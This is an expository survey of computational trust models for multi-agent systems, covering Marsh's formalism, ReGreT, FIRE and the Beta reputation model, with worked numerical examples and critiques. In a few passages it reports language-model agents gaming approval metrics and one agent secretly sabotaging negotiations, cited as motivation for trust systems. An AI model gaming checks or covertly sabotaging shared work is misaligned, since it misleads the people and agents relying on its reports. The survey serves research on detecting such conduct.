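# Computational trust models for multi-agent systems: how trust degrees, beliefs and risk are represented

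## What trust between software agents means, and the case used throughout

A computational trust model is a method a software agent uses to work out how far to rely on another agent whose behaviour it does not control. An agent here is a program that pursues a goal on its own for an owner. It may buy and sell, book computing time or move data. A multi-agent system is a collection of interacting agents, and it is open if agents with different owners can enter and leave it freely.

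When Marsh's *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept* (1994) gave artificial agents a trust value to calculate with, most of the existing literature on trust came from social psychology, sociology and philosophy. Marsh found many definitions in it but little precision. Later models also differ in what they mean by trust. Some compute a probability, others a belief about another agent's abilities and intentions, and others a willingness to take a risk.

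### Why an agent needs a model of trust

A company that writes all the agents in a system can make them cooperate, but nobody has that power in an open system. The survey *Trust in multi-agent systems* (Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings, 2004) explains that the agents in an open system serve different owners, so each designer has reason to build an agent that pursues its own gains. An agent can sell shoddy goods, leave as soon as the buyer pays, and return under a new identity with a clean record. Even honest agents may offer the same service at different speeds and levels of quality.

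Designers can write rules of interaction under which agents gain nothing by cheating. Ramchurn and colleagues call this system-level trust and distinguish it from individual-level trust, which consists of one agent's beliefs about the honesty of its partners. The rules have limits. In an English auction, where bidders call out rising prices in public, the auctioneer cannot tamper with the bids but does not learn what the goods are worth to the bidders, because a bidder does best by going just above the current price. In voting, some constraints that force truthful votes can make the problem computationally intractable. An agent also cannot find out everything about its partners, because it has limited memory, processing power and bandwidth. It therefore has to use the evidence it has to judge whatever the rules do not guarantee and it cannot check.

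Ordinary computer security does not solve this problem. Passwords and access controls protect the owner of a resource from intruders, but in many online dealings the danger comes from the party that offers the resource, as Jøsang points out in *Trust and Reputation Systems*, a tutorial chapter from 2007. A provider can misdescribe its service without breaking into any system, and possibly without breaking the law. Jøsang calls the remedy soft security, in which the members of a community rate one another and those who behave badly lose business.

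Agents built on large language models have made the question current again. *AgentReputation* (2026), a proposal for rating AI agents, is motivated by two problems. Agents can learn to score well on the metrics people use to approve their work without being good at the work, and existing systems give every check the same weight, whether it is a shallow automated test or an expert review. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), on repeated negotiation among language-model agents, cites studies that found such agents vulnerable to deception and manipulation. The older models still serve as a starting point. *Σ-Mem* (2026), which proposes a reliability memory for language-model agents, traces the idea of keeping a trust record for each agent back to systems from 2001 to 2006.

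### Trustor, trustee and the words around them

The *trustor* is the agent that trusts the *trustee*. The relation runs one way, so A may trust B while B has no opinion of A. Jøsang requires a trustor to be able to assess information and make decisions, but does not require this of the trustee, which can be a person, a company, a rope or a cryptographic key. Trust can therefore be mutual only if both parties can make such judgements.

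Every trust relation has a *scope*, the task or subject matter for which the trustor trusts the trustee, so a statement that A trusts B is incomplete without one. Marsh draws here on the sociologist Bernard Barber, who warned that people who perform well in one relationship may not deserve trust in another. A doctor's good reputation among existing patients gives a new patient a reason for confidence, but it is little evidence of how good a parent the doctor is. Likewise, an agent that moves files reliably may price them very badly.

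*Trustworthiness* is how the trustee actually behaves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property. The trustor holds the attitude and the trustee has the property, so either can change without the other. Suppose B completes nineteen jobs in twenty over the long run, but A dealt with it during a bad week. A does not trust B, even though B is trustworthy. *Pioneers*, a chapter of an open textbook on trust systems, concludes from the same distinction that engineers can build a machine that deserves trust but cannot make people trust it.

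*Reputation* is the opinion a community of agents holds about a trustee. It differs from trustworthiness because a community can be wrong, and from trust because a single trustor can disagree with the community. Jøsang illustrates the difference between trust and reputation with two sentences. "I trust you because of your good reputation" describes a trustor who knows what others think and relies on it. "I trust you despite your bad reputation" describes a trustor whose private knowledge, perhaps from long direct experience, outweighs the reputation. Personal experience usually counts for more than hearsay, but a trustor with no experience of the trustee has to use what others report. An agent can also have a reputation before it has done anything. Jøsang cites a 2001 study by Tadelis in which a new member inherits the reputation of its group.

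*Delegation* is the act of leaving a task to another agent and depending on the result. Trust, on most accounts, is a state of the agent rather than an act, so either can occur without the other. A may trust B for years and never delegate a task to it. An agent whose own connection has failed may delegate a task to a stranger it does not trust, because it has no other way to get the task done.

Delegating exposes the trustor to the trustee's failure, and the trustor can reduce that exposure by monitoring or constraining the trustee, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. But checking takes resources, and *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) treats trust as a way to save them. A delegator with higher trust can monitor and verify less, while agents with low trust face mandatory oversight and caps on the value of their transactions.

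### Three starting definitions

Most computational models go back to one of three definitions, two from the social sciences and one from research on agents themselves.

In the 1988 essay collection *Trust*, Gambetta equated trust with a level of subjective probability. In the wording that Marsh quotes, it is the probability an agent assigns to another agent performing a particular action. The first agent assigns this probability before it can monitor the action, or regardless of whether it ever could, and the action affects what the first agent itself does.

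A subjective probability is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly someone expects an event. An agent that puts the probability of a successful delivery at 0.8 would regard 80 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays one dollar if the delivery succeeds and nothing if it fails. Two agents that have seen different parts of B's record can assign different probabilities without either having made a mistake.

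Gambetta's two conditions narrow what counts as trust. If A could watch the job and step in at any moment, A would have little need to predict the outcome. An opinion also doesn't count if it has no bearing on A's own conduct. In Marsh's example, a man's view of his bank manager makes no difference when he asks a colleague to post a letter. Jøsang restates the definition more briefly, as the probability with which one party expects another to perform an action on which the first party's welfare depends. This version leaves out the condition about monitoring.

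The psychologist Morton Deutsch had defined trust differently in 1962. In his definition, a person faces an ambiguous path that may turn out well or badly depending on somebody else's behaviour, and perceives the bad outcome as stronger than the good one. Taking the path is a trusting choice, and refusing it is a distrustful one. *Pioneers* gives the example of parents who hire a babysitter, who stand to gain an evening at the cinema but could lose far more.

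Probability has a place in Deutsch's account, as one ingredient of the choice. In a hypothesis that Marsh reproduces, a person takes the path when

P₊ × V₊ > P₋ × V₋ + K

where V₊ and V₋ are the strengths of the good and the bad outcome as the person sees them, P₊ and P₋ are the subjective probabilities of each, and K is a "security level", a margin of safety that varies from one person to the next. Two people who agree on every probability and every payoff can still choose differently if their K differs.

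Deutsch also collected reasons for making the choice that have little to do with expecting a good result. In the story of the lady and the tiger, a king forces his daughter's suitor to open one of two doors. Behind one is a beautiful woman, and behind the other is a tiger. The princess points to a door, and the suitor opens it at once. He may do so because he is confident in her, because he despairs of escaping execution if he stays where he is, because hesitating would make him look like a coward, or because he likes to gamble. Deutsch lists nine such motives and emphasizes confidence.

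Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, call the condition that the possible loss must exceed the possible gain arbitrary, because people also need some trust for everyday decisions in which little is at stake. Marsh drops the condition as well. They seem right about ordinary usage. Without the condition, Deutsch's definition is still distinctive because it treats trust as a choice that leaves the trustor vulnerable to someone else.

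Castelfranchi and Falcone define trust as a mental state of the trustor. They first presented this definition in *Principles of Trust for MAS* (1998), where they also explained why trust is a bet. In the later paper they call trust "the mental counter-part of delegation", meaning a set of beliefs and goals, chiefly about what the trustee can and will do, that leads an agent to leave part of its plan to another. An agent can trust in this sense only if it has a goal for the trustee to bring about.

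Castelfranchi and Falcone argue that trust is more than a subjective probability. They were responding to the economist Oliver Williamson, who had argued that if economists use "trust" to mean a calculated risk, they should drop the word, since the terms probability, utility and risk already cover it. They agree that he would be right if trust were only a subjective probability. In their example, an anxious father whose daughter is out with a young man from his son's school asks his son about the young man's character, upbringing and morals, rather than the probability of an assault, because the answers are what would justify any estimate. Jøsang defends the word for a different reason, which is that economic theories of risk do not explain how to collect evidence about strangers on a network, combine it and pass it on, as trust systems do.

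Gambetta defines trust as an estimate, Deutsch as a choice, and Castelfranchi and Falcone as a state of mind. Suppose two agents both put B's chance of success at 0.8, but one hands over the job and the other refuses because it could not survive a failure. They trust B equally by Gambetta's definition but not by Deutsch's. Two agents can also reach 0.8 for different reasons. One may believe that B is skilled but sometimes neglects its work, and the other that B is diligent but sometimes not skilled enough. Their estimates are the same and their choices may be too, but their beliefs differ. The sensible remedy also differs, being an incentive in the first case and training in the second. The suitor who opens the door in despair makes a trusting choice by Deutsch's definition, although his estimate is low and he has no good opinion of anyone.

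The three partly overlap. Gambetta adds that calling someone trustworthy means judging the probability high enough to consider cooperating with them, which already points towards a decision. Jøsang keeps both notions, calling the estimate reliability trust and the willingness to depend decision trust. Marsh was at first drawn to subjective probability, but later wrote in *Can We See It?*, another chapter of the textbook, that trust "isn't a probabilistic notion".

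### The delivery case

A small numerical example lets us compare the models. Agent A has a data-delivery job that it might hand to agent B. A has some experience with B and a report on B from a third agent, C. A has been able to check some of C's earlier reports.

| What A knows | Figures |
|---|---|
| A's own earlier jobs with B | 10 jobs, 8 done well |
| C's report of its jobs with B | 20 jobs, 18 done well |
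| C's earlier reports that A could check | 8 reports, 6 right |
| What A gets if B succeeds | a gain of 100 |
| What A gets if B fails | a loss of 300 |

A is the trustor, B is the trustee, and the scope is data delivery. The table omits B's trustworthiness, meaning how it actually performs on such jobs, because A does not know it. It also omits B's reputation, because one report from one agent is not the view of a community. A has not yet delegated the job to B. The possible loss is three times the possible gain, so the case meets even Deutsch's strict condition.

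The figures are simpler than real evidence would be. Every job counts as either good or bad, whereas Ramchurn and colleagues observe that a slightly late delivery is better described as poor cooperation than as a betrayal. C may also have lower standards than A, or may have given B easier jobs, in which case C's 18 successes with B would not be equivalent to A's 8.

To represent trust as a number on a scale, a designer has to turn A's record with B into a value, explain what the value measures, and decide how high it must be before A gives B the job. A probability has a clearer meaning, but the model may not record how much evidence it is based on. Eight successes in ten jobs and eighty in a hundred give the same proportion, even though A has much less evidence in the first case.

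C's report covers twice as many jobs as A has seen for itself and gives a better picture of B, but C was wrong in two of the eight reports A could check. A trust model has to settle how much weight to give the report as evidence about B and how to combine it with A's own experience. It may also matter why C was wrong. Lying and honest error would give A different reasons to doubt C, but the count of six correct reports in eight doesn't distinguish between them.

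B's two failures on A's jobs raise a similar difficulty. B may have lacked the capacity or put a better-paying customer first, or the network may have gone down through no fault of B's. An account of trust as a set of beliefs has to distinguish these causes, but the table does not record why B failed.

Even with a single figure for B's reliability, A must weigh the payoffs before deciding whether to delegate, because it loses three times as much from a failure as it gains from a success. A model of the decision needs a minimum probability of success that justifies this risk. It also needs a rule for whether an agent that could not absorb a loss of 300 should refuse the job at odds that another agent would accept.

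## Trust as a number on a scale

In Marsh's formalism, agent A computes how much it trusts agent B with a job and how much trust the job requires, and cooperates if its trust exceeds the requirement. Two later models, ReGreT and FIRE, use a similar scale but calculate trust from ratings of past dealings.

### Basic, general and situational trust

*Basic trust* is an agent's overall readiness to trust, based on all its past experience. *General trust* is its trust in one particular agent, without reference to a specific task. *Situational trust* is its trust in that agent in a given situation, and it comes closest to trust with a scope. For example, Marsh would trust a brother to drive to the airport but not to fly the plane. An agent that meets a stranger can use its basic trust as its general trust until it has some experience with the stranger, or more cautiously start from zero.

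All three values lie in the range [−1, +1), which includes −1 but not +1. Marsh excludes +1 because it would represent blind trust, and trusting someone involves considering the evidence about them, which blind trust does not. Marsh keeps −1 because people usually reach complete distrust by thinking hard about what somebody has done, but has doubts about it because they may later meet someone even less trustworthy. Excluding +1 reflects the meaning of the word "trust" and hardly affects the calculations, as an agent can still hold a value of 0.999.

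Zero is harder to interpret. An agent may have a trust of zero in B because it has never met B, because it is impartial, or because good and bad experiences have cancelled out, and the stored value does not show which. Distrust is a negative value and implies a judgement against B. An agent that distrusts B has reason to look for another partner, while one with no opinion has reason to look for more information. In *And so, to Calculations*, a later textbook chapter, Marsh leaves the meaning of zero to whoever uses the model.

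### The trust formula and the threshold

An agent calculates situational trust by multiplying three numbers:

situational trust = utility × importance × estimated general trust

Utility measures what the agent stands to gain or lose, on a scale from −1 to 1, and importance measures how much the situation matters to the agent, on a scale from 0 to 1. *And so, to Calculations* illustrates the difference with the example of winning $10,000, which has the same monetary utility for everyone but is far more important to a person with an empty bank account than to a billionaire.

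Agent A estimates its general trust in agent B from the trust values it remembers holding in B in similar situations. The estimate depends on A's disposition. An optimist takes the highest of these values, a pessimist the lowest and a realist the mean. If A remembers values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.55, its estimate is 0.9 as an optimist, 0.55 as a pessimist and 0.75 as a realist. An optimist's estimate can therefore drop suddenly when A forgets the highest value, even if B has done nothing new.

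Marsh calls the trust that a situation requires the *cooperation threshold*:

threshold = perceived risk ÷ (perceived competence + estimated general trust) × importance

The threshold rises with risk and falls with competence. An earlier version of the formula had only competence in the denominator. Marsh added general trust so that an agent would have a higher threshold for working with another agent it trusted little. As a result, higher general trust both raises situational trust and lowers the threshold.

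Suppose A is a realist with an estimated general trust in B of 0.75. It puts the utility of the delivery at 0.8, its importance at 0.5, the risk at 0.5 and B's competence at 0.8. Situational trust is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.30. The threshold is 0.5 ÷ (0.8 + 0.75) × 0.5, or about 0.16, so A cooperates. If the risk were 0.7, the realist's threshold would rise to 0.23 and it would still cooperate. The pessimist would refuse, because its trust would be 0.22 and its threshold 0.26.

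These inputs are invented, because the figures in the delivery case do not determine them. One agent might rate the risk of losing 300 to gain 100 at 0.5, and another might rate it at 0.9. Marsh offers some guidance, such as averaging the competence that B showed in similar situations, but admits that he gives few concrete answers on how to calculate risk.

### Where the arithmetic goes wrong

The formulas give sensible results when every input is positive, but negative values, which the scale includes to represent distrust, cause problems. In the table below, utility stays at 0.8 and importance at 0.5.

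| General trust | Competence | Risk | Situational trust | Threshold | A's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.16 | cooperate |
| −0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.28 | −0.50 | cooperate |
| −0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.28 | −0.20 | refuse |
| −0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.28 | 2.50 | refuse |

In the second row, A distrusts B and thinks it incompetent, but cooperates because −0.28 is greater than −0.50. This happens because the denominator is negative when distrust outweighs competence. Risk and competence then have the reverse of their intended effects. A refuses B when the risk is 0.2 but accepts it when the risk is 0.5, and accepts B at a competence of 0.2 but refuses it at 0.8. At a competence of exactly 0.7, the denominator is zero and the threshold is undefined.

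Marsh concedes all this in a table of extreme values for the threshold, calls a negative threshold in such cases "clearly nonsensical", and attributes it to the general trust in the denominator. Marsh keeps the formula in the thesis anyway, arguing that its examples are not seriously affected. *And so, to Calculations* removes general trust from the denominator and sets any threshold below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1. This version gives a threshold of 1.25 in the second row, which Marsh would cut to 1, and A refuses.

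That repair does not help when utility and general trust are both negative. Suppose A expects a job to harm it (utility −0.8) and distrusts B (general trust −0.7). The two minus signs cancel, and situational trust is +0.28. With a risk of 0.2 and a competence of 0.9, the revised threshold is about 0.11. Situational trust is above the threshold, so A cooperates with B even though it distrusts B and expects the job to harm it.

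Marsh acknowledges this anomaly too, in the table for situational trust, where he calls the behaviour Machiavellian. Later in the thesis he defends it as a bonus, because A can trust a distrusted agent not to carry out the harmful task. This defence fails because, under the decision rule, a positive value is a reason to cooperate, so A would still go ahead with the job. Marsh's textbook chapter avoids the problem by assuming that utility is positive.

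Importance causes a different problem, which affects ordinary cases as well. It multiplies both situational trust and the threshold, so as long as it is above zero it cancels out, and A cooperates whenever

utility × estimated general trust > risk ÷ (competence + estimated general trust)

In the ordinary case this compares 0.60 with 0.32, whether the delivery is trivial or vital. Neither of Marsh's tables could reveal that importance cancels out, because both omit it. One varies utility and general trust, and the other varies risk and the sum of competence and trust. In one of the thesis's worked examples, an agent refuses help with moving furniture because its trust is 0.17 and the threshold is 0.243. Marsh attributes the high threshold to the importance of the job, which is 0.85. At an importance of 0.1, trust would be 0.02 and the threshold 0.029, so the agent would still refuse.

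Marsh notices a difficulty when importance is zero, because trust and the threshold are then both zero, and concludes that the agent will always cooperate. But under the thesis's rule the agent would refuse, since trust has to be above the threshold.

The thesis also contains an alternative for urgent jobs that divides the threshold by importance instead of multiplying it, so importance affects the decision. In the ordinary case, A would cooperate only if importance exceeded about 0.73. Marsh remarks that this version, meant to make cooperation easier, produces higher thresholds than the original for the same importance. The textbook's basic formula still multiplies both sides by importance, so importance cancels out. It no longer cancels out in an extended version that subtracts from the threshold the regret the agent expects to feel if it does not go ahead.

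### The Prisoner's Dilemma simulations

Marsh tested the formalism on the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the other player scores 0. After some trials in a conventional tournament, Marsh built the PlayGround, a grid of 10 by 19 squares where agents moved around and had to play whenever one tried to enter another's square. After each game, a trusting agent raised or lowered its general trust in the other agent, usually by 10%.

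The simplest experiment paired a suspicious realist, whose general trust in its partner was 0.08, with a trusting one at 0.86. The trusting agent cooperated every time and the suspicious one defected every time. After 112 rounds the suspicious agent had scored 555 points and its partner none, and after 170 rounds the suspicious agent still had not cooperated. When Marsh made it an optimist, it began to cooperate after 13 rounds, because an optimist uses the highest value it remembers, which in this case was always the latest. A realist with a memory of ten games took 127 rounds, and one with a memory of a single game took 22, because a realist averages the values it remembers and old low values keep that average down until the agent forgets them.

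Some values in these runs fell outside the model's scale. The trusting agent's situational trust was 3.71, although it should stay below 1, and the suspicious agent's threshold was 1.297, which no proper trust value could exceed. Marsh traces the excess to how the agents derived utility from the payoffs. With a general trust of 0.86, a situational trust of 3.71 requires a utility of at least 4.3. Because utility multiplies trust but does not appear in the threshold, these inflated utilities make cooperation much easier. The error therefore affects the number of rounds before cooperation, but probably not the ranking of optimist and realist.

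Larger experiments put 21 agents on the grid for 250 cycles. Three of them allow a rough comparison:

| Population | Movement | Mean score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 trusting agents, 6 random players | random | 105 | 230, a random player |
| 15 trusting agents, 6 random players | trusting agents steer towards agents they trust | 187 | 302, a random player |
| 21 trusting agents | agents steer towards agents they trust | 277 | 468, a realist |

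When agents could control their own movement, they formed groups whose members kept cooperating. The realist that scored 468 was in the middle of such a group and never defected. Marsh scattered the agents by hand after 100 cycles, and a group soon formed around that realist again. In the mixed populations, random players did well by exploiting the others. The top scorer in the first row defected almost every time.

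The results show that trust values can hold a cooperative group together, but they are weak evidence that the formalism makes good decisions. An agent's score is a running total, so agents that stand close together play more games and score more, whatever their strategy. Marsh reports single runs chosen as typical, without averages over repeated runs. The experiments also lacked a control group that could steer but had no trust values. The closest was a run with tit-for-tat agents, which copied their partner's previous move and steered by a cruder rule.

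The simulations also exposed a flaw in the updating rule. Marsh had chosen a scale with negative values to distinguish distrust from no trust, but the rule changed trust by a percentage, so trust could never cross zero. An agent that cuts its trust by 10% after each defection goes from 0.5 to 0.45 to 0.405 and never reaches distrust, however often its partner cheats. Likewise, an agent that starts with distrust can never come to trust. Marsh ran one more experiment that changed general trust in fixed steps of 0.05, which allows it to cross zero.

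### Building the value from ratings: ReGreT and FIRE

Marsh left the question of how trust should change with experience for further work. In *REGRET*, Sabater and Sierra start from experience. An agent using their model, usually written ReGreT, compares what it expected from a deal with what it got, then rates each aspect separately from −1 (absolutely negative) to 1 (absolutely positive). In their example, a product arrives five days late at the agreed price, but its quality is C instead of the expected A. The buyer might rate the delivery date at −0.5 and rate the quality separately.

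The agent's opinion of its partner on one aspect is a weighted mean of its ratings, with more weight on recent ones. It can then combine aspects, so a buyer judging a seller might give quality 60% of the weight, price 20% and delivery date 20%. If the buyer has never dealt with the seller, it can use ratings of other members of the seller's group.

In the delivery case, A might rate each good job 1 and each bad job −1. If B does eight good jobs and two bad ones, its plain mean rating is 0.6. Sabater and Sierra give one example of a recency weight, which is the time of each rating divided by the present time. If the jobs took place at times 1 to 10, the last job counts ten times as much as the first. B then gets 0.89 if its two failures came first and 0.31 if they came last. Marsh's realist would ignore the order of the jobs, but A has good reason to care whether B is improving or getting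 worse.

However, the example weight has the flaw of depending on when A's clock started. If the clock had started earlier, so that the same jobs took place at times 1001 to 1010, the weights would be almost equal and B would get 0.60 in either order, even though B's conduct was the same. Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt (2006), in *An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems*, criticize ReGreT for this, arguing that its weights do not really reflect how recent a rating is.

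ReGreT also produces a separate reliability figure, which Marsh's formalism lacks. It has two parts. One rises with the number of ratings n until n reaches a level m, chosen by the designer, at which more experience adds nothing:

N = sin(πn ÷ 2m), or 1 once n is above m

The other part, D, is 1 minus the average distance of the ratings from their mean, so it is high when the ratings agree. Reliability is a weighted average of N and D.

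If m is 20, the two parts have equal weight and recency is ignored, A's ten jobs with B give N = 0.71 and D = 0.36, for a reliability of 0.53. Eighty good jobs in a hundred give the same trust value of 0.6 but a reliability of 0.68, so the measure distinguishes a short record from a long one. But a single good job gives N = 0.08 and D = 1, because there are no other ratings for it to differ from, and its reliability is 0.54, slightly higher than after ten jobs. If agreement counts for only a fifth of the total, reliability is 0.26 after one job and 0.64 after ten, which is more sensible. A designer therefore has to choose the weights with care, and a reliability figure can be interpreted only by someone who knows them.

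Sabater and Sierra tested ReGreT on a trader who behaves well to build up a reputation and then starts cheating. On a scale from 0 to 3,000, the trader reached 2,400 over 66 deals and then behaved at a level of 720 for the next 134. ReGreT, using only the last 20 ratings, followed the change quickly, as did an earlier system called Sporas. The averaging method of Amazon Auctions was much slower. A plain average of 66 ratings around 2,400 and 134 around 720 would still be about 1,270 at the end. The test supports forgetting old ratings when behaviour changes abruptly, but it does not show that a short memory also makes the value less steady when behaviour stays the same.

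Huynh and colleagues' FIRE model also averages weighted ratings on a scale from −1 to 1 and gives each result a reliability figure. It draws on the agent's own dealings with the trustee, other ties to it (such as having the same owner), reports from witnesses, and references that the trustee itself supplies. These references, which Huynh and colleagues call certified reputation, help a new agent that has no experience of anyone in the system and cannot find witnesses.

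Huynh and colleagues tested FIRE in a simulated open system where consumer agents chose among providers of varying quality, and measured the utility that consumers gained from their choices. Consumers that used the combined sources gained more than those that relied on one or two. FIRE outperformed the benchmark models in a variety of populations and coped with changes in the environment, and certified reputation made it significantly more robust. This comparison is more informative than the PlayGround scores because it tests whether trust values lead to better choices of partner. It does not test whether a value of 0.6 is correct, since a consumer can choose well as long as the better provider gets the higher number.

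### What a point on the scale measures

Marsh writes that trust has no units and leaves the interpretation of the values to the reader, but also interprets them in two ways. In one passage, a value is the subjective probability that the trustee will behave in a trustworthy way. In another, it is the probability that the trustor will behave as if it trusts the trustee. These probabilities are about different agents and can differ widely when a trustor has no alternative partner. Neither interpretation explains a value of −0.7, because a probability cannot be negative.

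A designer could convert trust values to probabilities. Marsh suggests that probabilities below 0.5 would correspond to distrust and those from 0.5 upwards to trust. The simplest conversion of this kind turns a trust value of 0 into a probability of 0.5, 0.3 into 0.65 and 0.6 into 0.8. An agent with a trust value of 0.6 is then about 1.2 times as likely to perform as one with 0.3, not twice as likely. The ratio between two trust values, like the ratio between 20 and 10 degrees Celsius, depends on where the scale puts its zero.

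Marsh's formula nevertheless treats 0.6 as twice 0.3, since doubling general trust doubles situational trust. Moving the zero also changes the results. A general trust of −0.7 becomes 0.15 on the converted scale, and the situational trust calculated from it changes from −0.28 to +0.06. Marsh acknowledges that the formalism must be modified to work with another range of values.

The spacing between values also affects decisions. Suppose A replaced every trust value with its cube. All trustees would keep their rank, and −1 and 0 would stay the same. But in the ordinary case, general trust would fall from 0.75 to 0.42, situational trust would fall to 0.17, and the threshold would rise to 0.20, so A would refuse the job it previously accepted. The formulas therefore depend on more than the ranking, and Marsh provides no procedure for determining which spacing is right. Models that explicitly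 define trust as a probability can settle this, because a probability can be checked against how often the event occurs.

The values in ReGreT have a clearer origin, since they are averages of ratings, but an average can hide important differences. B gets 0.6 if it does eight jobs perfectly and ruins two, but also if it does all ten decently and A rates each one 0.6. An agent that could not survive a failed delivery would much prefer the second record. ReGreT also measures how closely the ratings agree, which gives 0.36 for the first record and 1 for the second, but an agent that looks only at the trust value cannot tell the two records apart.

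Comparing values across agents is even harder. Marsh describes a person who trusts someone at 50%, which he regards as average, and passes the figure on to a listener who regards it as very high. The listener may then trust that someone with more than the speaker would think wise. Marsh considers replacing numbers with labels, such as "high medium trust" for anything from 0.5 to 0.75, but concedes that people can disagree about labels just as easily. Labels also make it impossible to say that one agent is slightly more trusted than another with the same label.

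Two agents can assign different trust values to a third even if they have seen the same conduct and use the same formula. Sabater and Sierra point out that a five-day delay may be a disaster for one agent and no problem for another. Suppose B delivers eight jobs on time and two late, and A and C each average their ratings of the ten jobs. Both rate an on-time job 1, but A rates a late job −1 and C rates it 0, so A's value for B is 0.6 and C's is 0.8. Neither has made a mistake, but A would be wrong to take C's 0.8 as evidence that B performed better than A had observed.

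In their simulations, Huynh and colleagues found that Sporas, which keeps one central reputation value for each agent, was very sensitive to noise from raters' differing points of view. An agent that ranks its partners only by its own ratings avoids this noise as long as it applies the same standards throughout. If it also uses other agents' ratings, it needs a way to find out what their numbers mean.

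## Trust as a probability, and how much evidence stands behind it

If agent A's trust in agent B is the probability that B will do the next job well, about three quarters of the jobs to which A gives a probability of 0.75 should go well. The *Beta model* calculates this probability from counts of good and bad outcomes. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) used the model to rate traders in online commerce, and many later trust systems rely on it.

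### From counts to a probability

The model assumes that B has a success rate θ between 0 and 1. Each job succeeds with probability θ, like the toss of a biased coin. A cannot observe θ, but it can work out how plausible each value is.

Before the first job, A treats every value of θ as equally plausible. This is the uniform prior, and its graph is a flat line of height 1. Then A considers the record, which in the delivery case is eight good jobs and two bad ones. If θ were 0.8, that sequence of outcomes would have a probability of 0.8⁸ × 0.2², or about 0.0067. If θ were 0.5, the probability would be about 0.0010. The record therefore makes 0.8 almost seven times as plausible as 0.5. A does this for every value of θ and rescales the curve so that the area under it is 1. With r good and s bad outcomes, the result is

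f(θ) = θʳ(1 − θ)ˢ ÷ ∫₀¹ xʳ(1 − x)ˢ dx

This curve is the Beta distribution with parameters r + 1 and s + 1. Each new outcome adds 1 to r or s, so A needs to store only two numbers. To get a probability for the next job, A takes the average value of θ under the curve:

expected value = (r + 1) ÷ (r + s + 2)

For B this is 9 ÷ 12 = 0.75. It is lower than the raw proportion of 0.8 because the uniform prior has the same effect as one extra success and one extra failure. The formula gives 0.5 for a stranger and 0.67 after a single success, when the raw proportion would be 1.

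A designer can choose a different prior. Jøsang generalizes the formula to (r + Ca) ÷ (r + s + C), where a is the *base rate*, the probability A would assign without any evidence about B, and C is the weight of the prior. The original formula has a = 0.5 and C = 2. The base rate can come from the community's average record, so in a market where 90% of jobs go well, a would be 0.9 and B would get 0.82.

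*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which studies the reliability of teams of language-model agents, uses a set of priors and reports the range of expected values they produce. Suppose A considers a sceptical prior that adds three failures to the original formula and a hopeful one that adds three successes. B's expected value is then 0.60 under the sceptical prior and 0.80 under the hopeful one. If B had done eighty good jobs in a hundred, the range would be only 0.77 to 0.80. The range shows how much the answer depends on the prior, but it doesn't account for luck in the record.

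### Assumptions of the model

The Beta model assumes that outcomes are independent once θ is fixed, so it treats each one as a separate piece of evidence. If a single network outage caused both of B's job failures, the model still counts them as two pieces of evidence.

It also assumes that every outcome is either good or bad. Jøsang and Ismail relax this assumption by letting a rater split an outcome, for example into half a success and half a failure, and give it more weight if the transaction was valuable. Splitting still hides some differences, so Jøsang describes an extension, based on the Dirichlet distribution, that keeps a separate count for each level of quality. Suppose there are five levels, and one trustee gets ten ratings at the middle level while another gets five at the bottom and five at the top. Both average 0.5, so an average like ReGreT's doesn't distinguish them. The extended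 model gives the first trustee a 0.87 probability of performing at the middle level next time, and gives the second a 0.45 probability for each extreme.

Someone also has to decide what counts as a success. In the experiments of *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, five language-model agents negotiated repeatedly while one of them secretly tried to prevent any agreement. After each game, every agent reported how many positive and negative observations it had made of each of the others. A compromise confirmed by another party counted as positive, and an unexplained withdrawal of support counted as negative. The Beta formula turned these counts into trust values, which reliably identified the saboteur in every condition. The accuracy of these values still depends on the counts, which here relied on a language model's judgement.

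The third assumption, a fixed success rate, is often the least realistic. *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models* (ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone, 2009) gives the example of an agent that switches between a normal mode and a "do-not-disturb" mode, so no single θ describes its behaviour in both.

### Forgetting old outcomes

Jøsang and Ismail account for changing behaviour with a *forgetting factor* λ between 0 and 1. Before adding a new outcome, A multiplies both of its old counts by λ. With λ = 1, A forgets nothing, and with λ = 0, it remembers only the latest outcome.

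With λ set to 0.9, B's expected value is 0.79 if its two failures came first and 0.66 if they came last. Because a job's weight depends only on how many jobs have followed it, forgetting avoids the flaw in ReGreT's example weights, which changed with the starting time of A's clock.

A lower λ makes the estimate respond faster. ElSalamouny and colleagues consider a trustee that succeeds five times and then fails once. The failure lowers its expected value from 0.86 to 0.75 without forgetting, and from 0.75 to just under 0.50 with λ = 0.5.

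Forgetting limits how much evidence A can accumulate. The two counts together cannot exceed 1 ÷ (1 − λ), which is 10 for λ = 0.9 and 2 for λ = 0.5. With λ = 0.9, A's estimate would never rise above 11 ÷ 12, or about 0.92, even if B never failed again. ElSalamouny and colleagues write that an agent with this λ is never more certain than it would be after eight observations without forgetting, but the bound they prove allows ten.

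Choosing λ is also hard. One proposal they discuss is 1 − 1/m, where m is roughly the number of observations over which the trustee's behaviour stays the same, but they found no method for estimating m. They compared forgetting with a hidden Markov model, in which the trustee moves between unseen states that each have their own success rate. They derived a formula for the error that forgetting causes and found that this error depends heavily on how stable the trustee is. Recent outcomes are a good guide only if the trustee tends to stay in its current state.

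Liu (2018), in *A Survey on Trust Modeling from a Bayesian Perspective*, places these methods in a common scheme. At each step, the trustor predicts how θ may have changed, then updates the prediction with the new outcome. The plain Beta model is the special case in which θ never changes. None of these models is designed for a trustee that builds up a good record in order to exploit it, since such a trustee can choose when to change its behaviour.

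In some systems, past behaviour counts for less as time passes. In *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), an inactive agent's trust value moves towards 0.5, covering half the remaining distance every 30 days. This stops an agent from relying indefinitely on an old reputation, but it also helps bad agents. An agent with a value of 0.1 rises to 0.4 after 60 days of inactivity.

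### Why one probability is too little

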